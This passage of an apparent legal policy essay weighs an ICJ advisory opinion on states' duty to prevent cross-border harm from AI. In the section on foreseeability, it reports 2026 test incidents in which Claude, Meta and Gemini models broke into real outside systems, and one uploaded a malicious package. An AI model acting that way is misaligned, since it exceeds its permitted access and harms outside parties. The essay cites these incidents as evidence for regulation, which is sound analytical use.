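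A request could also disturb the weapons talks. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that in Geneva that November, Secretary-General Guterres asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A request to the Court might lead states to stop bargaining and wait for the judges, or give opponents an excuse to walk out. A permissive answer would also help governments that see no need for a treaty.

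This risk is real, but the talks are already making little progress. They proceed by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a result, and campaigners accuse Russia and the United States of much of the blocking so far. The nuclear weapons request did no visible harm to the disarmament talks of its time. The timing may also suit the negotiators. The Court took 19 months to answer on nuclear weapons and 28 on climate change, so if the Assembly asked in March 2027, the answer would probably come between late 2028 and the summer of 2029, when states will have to decide what to do with whatever the talks have produced.

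The hardest objection to answer is that the great powers might become less willing to accept limits on AI or share information about its risks if a majority requested an opinion against their wishes. A few countries control the most advanced AI, and their cooperation matters more than the votes of a hundred others. A request could damage the Manchester Compact in particular, since the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia.

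However, the United States has already rejected international governance of AI, so a request would do little to reduce its cooperation at the UN. US-China talks depend mainly on what each country fears from the other, and an Assembly vote is unlikely to change that. Countries outside those talks could wait a long time for an agreement that considers their interests, and they have few ways besides a request to press for one.

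The objection does justify a short delay on the harm question. Sponsors could wait until the G20 has considered the compact, much as the African Group waited over Chagos while Britain and Mauritius negotiated. Meanwhile, they could use the May 2027 Dialogue to seek support for a resolution affirming that international law applies to civilian AI, as the Assembly has already affirmed for military AI. If governments would not vote for that resolution, they would be unlikely to vote to request an advisory opinion.

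## What an opinion on dangerous AI could say and change

Suppose the Assembly asked the Court what states must do to prevent AI developed or used under their control from causing serious harm to other states. The Court would probably answer that states already have a duty to prevent such harm, and that they must therefore regulate the companies that build AI. It would have less law and weaker evidence than it had on climate change, so it would probably say much less about how strict the regulation must be.

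### Whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that AI systems capable of causing harm would not stay within one jurisdiction. A country at risk from a model built abroad needs a rule that binds the country where the developer works. The Court's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which it later cited on climate change, provides such a rule. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

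*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds two conditions in that reasoning. The state must know that harm to another state's rights could come from its territory, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing that harm through reasonable action. The Court later applied the same reasoning to Iran's failure to protect the US embassy in Tehran.

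The objection that the duty is mainly environmental has some support in the work of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying law. In 2001 it limited its articles on cross-border harm to activities that threaten damage through their "physical consequences". The articles would cover a model that helped someone release a virus or cut off a city's power, but they might not cover one that helped someone steal data or manipulate an election.

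Governments have also argued for years about almost the same question in cybersecurity. At the UN they have agreed only on a voluntary norm that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful cyber activity on its territory. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France are among those that consider the duty binding. An opponent could ask how states can have a binding duty to stop AI from hacking if they have not agreed on one to stop human hackers.

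This is the best legal objection to a broad answer. The Court could reply, as it did on climate change, that a general duty covers new ways of causing the same harm. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) also starts from existing due diligence obligations when discussing the risks of AI. The reply works well for deaths, physical damage and attacks on essential services, but is weaker for economic and political harm, which the Court might leave undecided.

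### What governments could foresee

The Court set a stringent standard on climate change partly because the risk was beyond dispute. AI researchers disagree about whether the gravest danger, a loss of human control, exists. But under the climate opinion, states must act on plausible signs of danger even before scientists agree.

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence of one such risk. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were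 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Two other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies.

After these disclosures, a government that hosts an AI developer can hardly claim not to know that a failed test may reach other people's computers. The incidents are much weaker evidence for a lasting loss of control over AI, because human mistakes gave the models their internet access and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A break-in of this kind may do too little damage to count as significant harm to another state. The Court could reasonably treat intrusions by AI as an established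 risk and a lasting loss of control as a plausible one, and expect states to take precautions against both.

| | Climate change, 2025 | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Nearly universal, with a temperature goal | No global treaty; a Council of Europe convention of 2024 sets no limit for advanced models |
| Science | Three decades of reports that governments review line by line | A new UN panel, and disagreement about the gravest risks |
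| Evidence | Mostly public | Largely in the hands of companies |
| Harm so far | Measured around the world | Separate incidents |
| Sources of the risk | Every country | Mainly developers in a few countries, and users anywhere |

The last row helps a state that wants to complain. Nobody can trace a flood to one power station, but investigators can often identify the company whose model broke into a network. They may still struggle to explain why the model did it. Marques (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* that the complex internal processes of machine-learning systems make it harder to prove causation. Sayapin (2026) thinks, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, that AI changes the conditions under which lawyers can attribute responsibility at all. That seems too strong for a duty to regulate, because a claimant would have to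 show what the government failed to require, which doesn't depend on understanding the model.

### What governments would have to require of developers

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) describes a deepening imbalance between public governance and private control of AI. The climate opinion deals with private control by holding the state responsible for its own failure to regulate. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills, the model gets onto the internet by mistake, and it shuts down a hospital's computers in another country. The Court would look at whether the host state had required companies to isolate such tests, had inspectors who could check that they did, and had a way to learn of an escape and warn other countries. The state would not be responsible for everything the model did.

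If the state had all this in place and the company secretly broke the rules, the state probably met its duty, even though the hospital lost its computers. If the state had left safety to voluntary company policies even after the summer of 2026, its conduct would be much harder to defend.

The climate opinion also requires states to seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk. For AI, much of that information is in company test results, so a diligent government would probably need legal power to demand them. Any reasonable precaution also has to come before a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall every copy afterward.

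The judges would probably not prescribe particular tools, but lawyers have begun to suggest some. Luo (2026) proposes governing compute, the computing power that AI needs, to reduce the risk of hostile AI operations that fall short of armed force. Luo treats compute governance as a practical way for states to meet their legal duty of due diligence. A state could, for example, make data centres check who is renting very large amounts of computing power. The United States and China would have to do more than other states because they have the most developers and expertise.

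States would also have to cooperate, though it is uncertain how much. The duty to cooperate on climate change rests partly on many environmental agreements, and AI has no comparable set. The Court could more easily find a modest duty to share information about serious dangers. The law of the sea tribunal held in 2001 that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear plant. The Court is very unlikely to find a duty to conclude an AI treaty, because no existing treaty contains a promise about AI like the one nuclear powers made about disarmament in Article VI of the NPT.

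### The argument from precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the danger of human extinction gives states a duty to regulate AI. Their first basis is the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage even without full scientific certainty. They argue that this principle has spread from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and is now part of general international law. Their second basis is the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from threats to life as well as to refrain from killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee extends this protection to "reasonably foreseeable" threats, even if no one dies, and has considered dangers from rising seas ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human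 Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude from these two bases that a state must do the same for AI, whoever develops it.

The first step is the most doubtful. As the article acknowledges, a World Trade Organization appeal body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. The climate opinion, which came after the article, gives precaution a smaller role than the article does, treating it as a guide to what due diligence requires rather than as a separate obligation. The Court also held in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. That weighs against the article's view that it is logical to make developers prove their products are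 safe.

Critics of AI regulation also object that it brings certain losses to prevent a speculative danger. Slower progress in medicine also leads to deaths, so precaution might be a reason for or against regulation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden answer that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, meaning the least expensive way to reduce a danger, and does not require proof that the benefits exceed the costs. They add that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This is a good answer to the claim that governments may do nothing, but it helps much less in choosing between, say, safety tests and a moratorium. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden leave the form of regulation to others.

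A further objection is that states owe human rights duties mainly to people under their jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has extended these duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities in a state's territory, but in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to do so in a climate case. China has never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has long maintained that the treaty applies only within its own territory. These limits could defeat a claim about a hospital abroad, but they matter much less for extinction, because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people whom the state undeniably has to protect.

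The argument is therefore easiest to defend if it claims only that a government that knows of a credible threat to its people's lives must assess it and take reasonable precautions, without waiting for scientists to agree. Recent UN work supports this. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the UN human rights office wants states to carry out systematic checks from design to operation, especially for high-risk public and military uses. The Court could adopt this narrower argument without endorsing precaution as a general principle of law.

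### Weapons "of the future"

The Court would have much more to build on when it comes to weapons. In paragraph 86 of its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". No state had argued that nuclear weapons were exempt because they were new. The Court also called the Martens clause, which protects people whom no treaty covers, an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. A government could not plausibly claim that an autonomous drone falls outside humanitarian law because the law's drafters never imagined one.

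Paragraph 86 settles which law applies but not what that law requires. In the same opinion, the judges agreed that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons but could not say whether every use would break it. For autonomous weapons, the Court would have to decide whether a human must judge each attack, or whether a commander may make the judgment hours earlier, when sending the weapon out. It would also have to decide what counts as a weapon, and whether that includes a program that only recommends targets, since an officer with twenty seconds to approve each recommendation may have little real control.

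Roscini (2026), in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, notes that AI makes it harder to comply with the rules on fighting and to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. He looks to Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. This duty could apply when a ministry buys or tests a system, before anyone uses it in battle. But humanitarian law would not cover a company's failed test in peacetime, so an opinion on weapons could not replace one on cross-border harm.

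The Court observed in 1996 that new means of combat had made specific bans necessary, such as those on expanding bullets and poison gas, without casting doubt on the older principles. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could quote that passage. Specific bans have usually applied alongside general rules, so a finding that existing law applies to these weapons would be a poor argument against negotiating a ban.

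### Where the Court might stop

The Court only states existing law, and no treaty or settled practice says how capable a model must be before a government has to license it, or what probability of disaster is too high. If states asked for a number, the judges would probably decline to give one. They would also lack facts, because they can't test a secret military model, and governments would be as reluctant to describe their best systems as the nuclear powers were to say when they would use nuclear weapons.

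A state might also claim that its survival depends on advanced AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* observes that rivals now see being first to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as "a matter of survival and deterrence". The Court gave weight to both survival and deterrence in 1996.

The claim is weaker for AI. The Court left the nuclear question open only for "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", and a rival's progress in a laboratory is not an armed attack. A state could plead necessity instead, but necessity is hard to establish, as the wall opinion shows, and does not excuse serious damage to another state's essential interests. Above all, a duty of care does not forbid a state to build advanced AI, so the state would have to show that isolating its tests or reporting accidents would endanger its survival. That is much harder than showing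 that it needs the technology.

The survival claim would be stronger against a complete ban, and it could also grow stronger over time. The Court took account of nuclear deterrence because many states had practised it for decades, and governments that keep describing AI as essential to deterrence may eventually have a practice to cite.

### What an answer could change

**National courts** in some countries could be the first to use an opinion. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights to order deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Kouchakji (2026), in *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action*, expects the climate resolution to become a reference point for future litigation. Campaigners could bring similar cases over AI in countries whose judges give international law a large role. They would have less success in the United States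 and China, where most of the leading developers are. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that even a binding judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts, and Chinese courts are unlikely to overrule their government on a strategic technology.

**Legislation** is probably a more important channel. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on advanced AI after opponents had called the dangers it addressed "speculative fiction", though the state passed a narrower law the next year. An opinion that plausible dangers require action would weaken such objections and give ministries a list of measures to consider. It would do little to ease the fear of losing investment. It could even do harm if the Court called the light regulation that many states now have sufficient, because companies would then quote the opinion against stricter rules.

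An opinion could let governments start treaty talks with the details instead of arguing about whether they have any obligations. That would help most with sharing information about accidents, where the general duty is fairly clear but the practical arrangements are missing. The General Assembly could then repeat the Court's findings in resolutions and ask states to report on what they had done, as it has begun to do on climate change. Such resolutions would matter as evidence of customary law only if governments also changed their practice.

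The United States and China would be the hardest to influence. A customary duty on AI would bind the United States without its signature, and Foster makes the same point about US climate duties in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*. But the United States would probably deny that the duty exists. A state that persistently objects while a new custom is forming can sometimes avoid being bound by it, so the Court would have to present the duty as an old rule applied to a new danger.

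An opinion might still be useful where the US and Chinese governments already say similar things. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this. If the Court found that humanitarian law requires human control, other countries would have a text to hold both governments to, although it would not make either of them slow down.

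### The time an opinion takes

The Court took seven months to answer the General Assembly on Israel's wall, ten months on aid to Gaza, 18 to 21 months on nuclear weapons, Kosovo, Chagos and Israel's presence in the occupied territory, and almost 28 months on climate change. AI can change a great deal in that time. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than one per cent in February.

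An opinion on dangerous AI might be out of date when the Court delivered it if the judges based their findings on what models could do when states filed their written statements. In the nuclear case, states filed their main statements about a year before the Court gave its opinion.

A statement of general duties would last longer. Paragraph 86 is still useful thirty years later because it does not depend on how any weapon works, and under the climate opinion, due diligence becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. Sponsors should therefore ask about obligations without naming kinds of AI model. They could also ask for an urgent answer, but the Court might then have too little time to examine the facts. Judge Buergenthal's main complaint about the wall opinion, the fastest of these opinions, was that the Court had not examined enough facts. Even an urgent opinion would come too late to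 help with an emergency that lasts days or weeks.

### A clause for an AI treaty

If states eventually write an AI treaty with an agency to supervise it, they could agree in advance to obey the Court's opinions on what the treaty means. A clause might read:

> 1. If the Agency and a party disagree about the meaning of this treaty and do not settle the matter within three months, the Agency shall request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice if either side asks.
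> 2. All parties to this treaty shall accept the opinion as decisive.
> 3. Until the Court answers, the party shall follow the Agency's interim safety instructions.

The first paragraph would work only if the General Assembly authorised the agency to request opinions. If an inspector demanded to see a company's test results and the government replied that the treaty did not cover them, the agency could then ask the Court for an opinion. The agency could not sue, so without this paragraph it would have to rely on arbitration or diplomacy.

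The second paragraph goes further than section 30 of the UN privileges convention, which makes an opinion decisive only for the two sides in a dispute. Under the second paragraph, an opinion would bind every member, so no government could claim that a ruling on a competitor's laboratory did not apply to its own. The third paragraph is there because the Court is slow. Without it, a company could finish training and release a disputed model before the judges held a hearing.

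States would have strong reasons to refuse. They would be agreeing in advance to accept answers to questions nobody can yet foresee, about a technology that many of them connect with military power. A government might have to reveal secrets to defend itself, or keep them and risk losing. The third paragraph would let an agency halt a valuable project for two years over what might turn out to be a misreading of the treaty. Given China's reservation to section 30 and the United States' record of opposing requests for opinions, neither country is likely to volunteer.

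The drafters could allow members to opt out, but the states with the most advanced AI would be the most likely to do so. A better compromise might be to limit the clause to a few matters, such as inspectors' immunity and the duty to report accidents, and to put a short time limit on interim instructions. Governments would then keep the hardest decisions about which models to allow, but a state that had promised to report accidents could not decide alone what that promise required.
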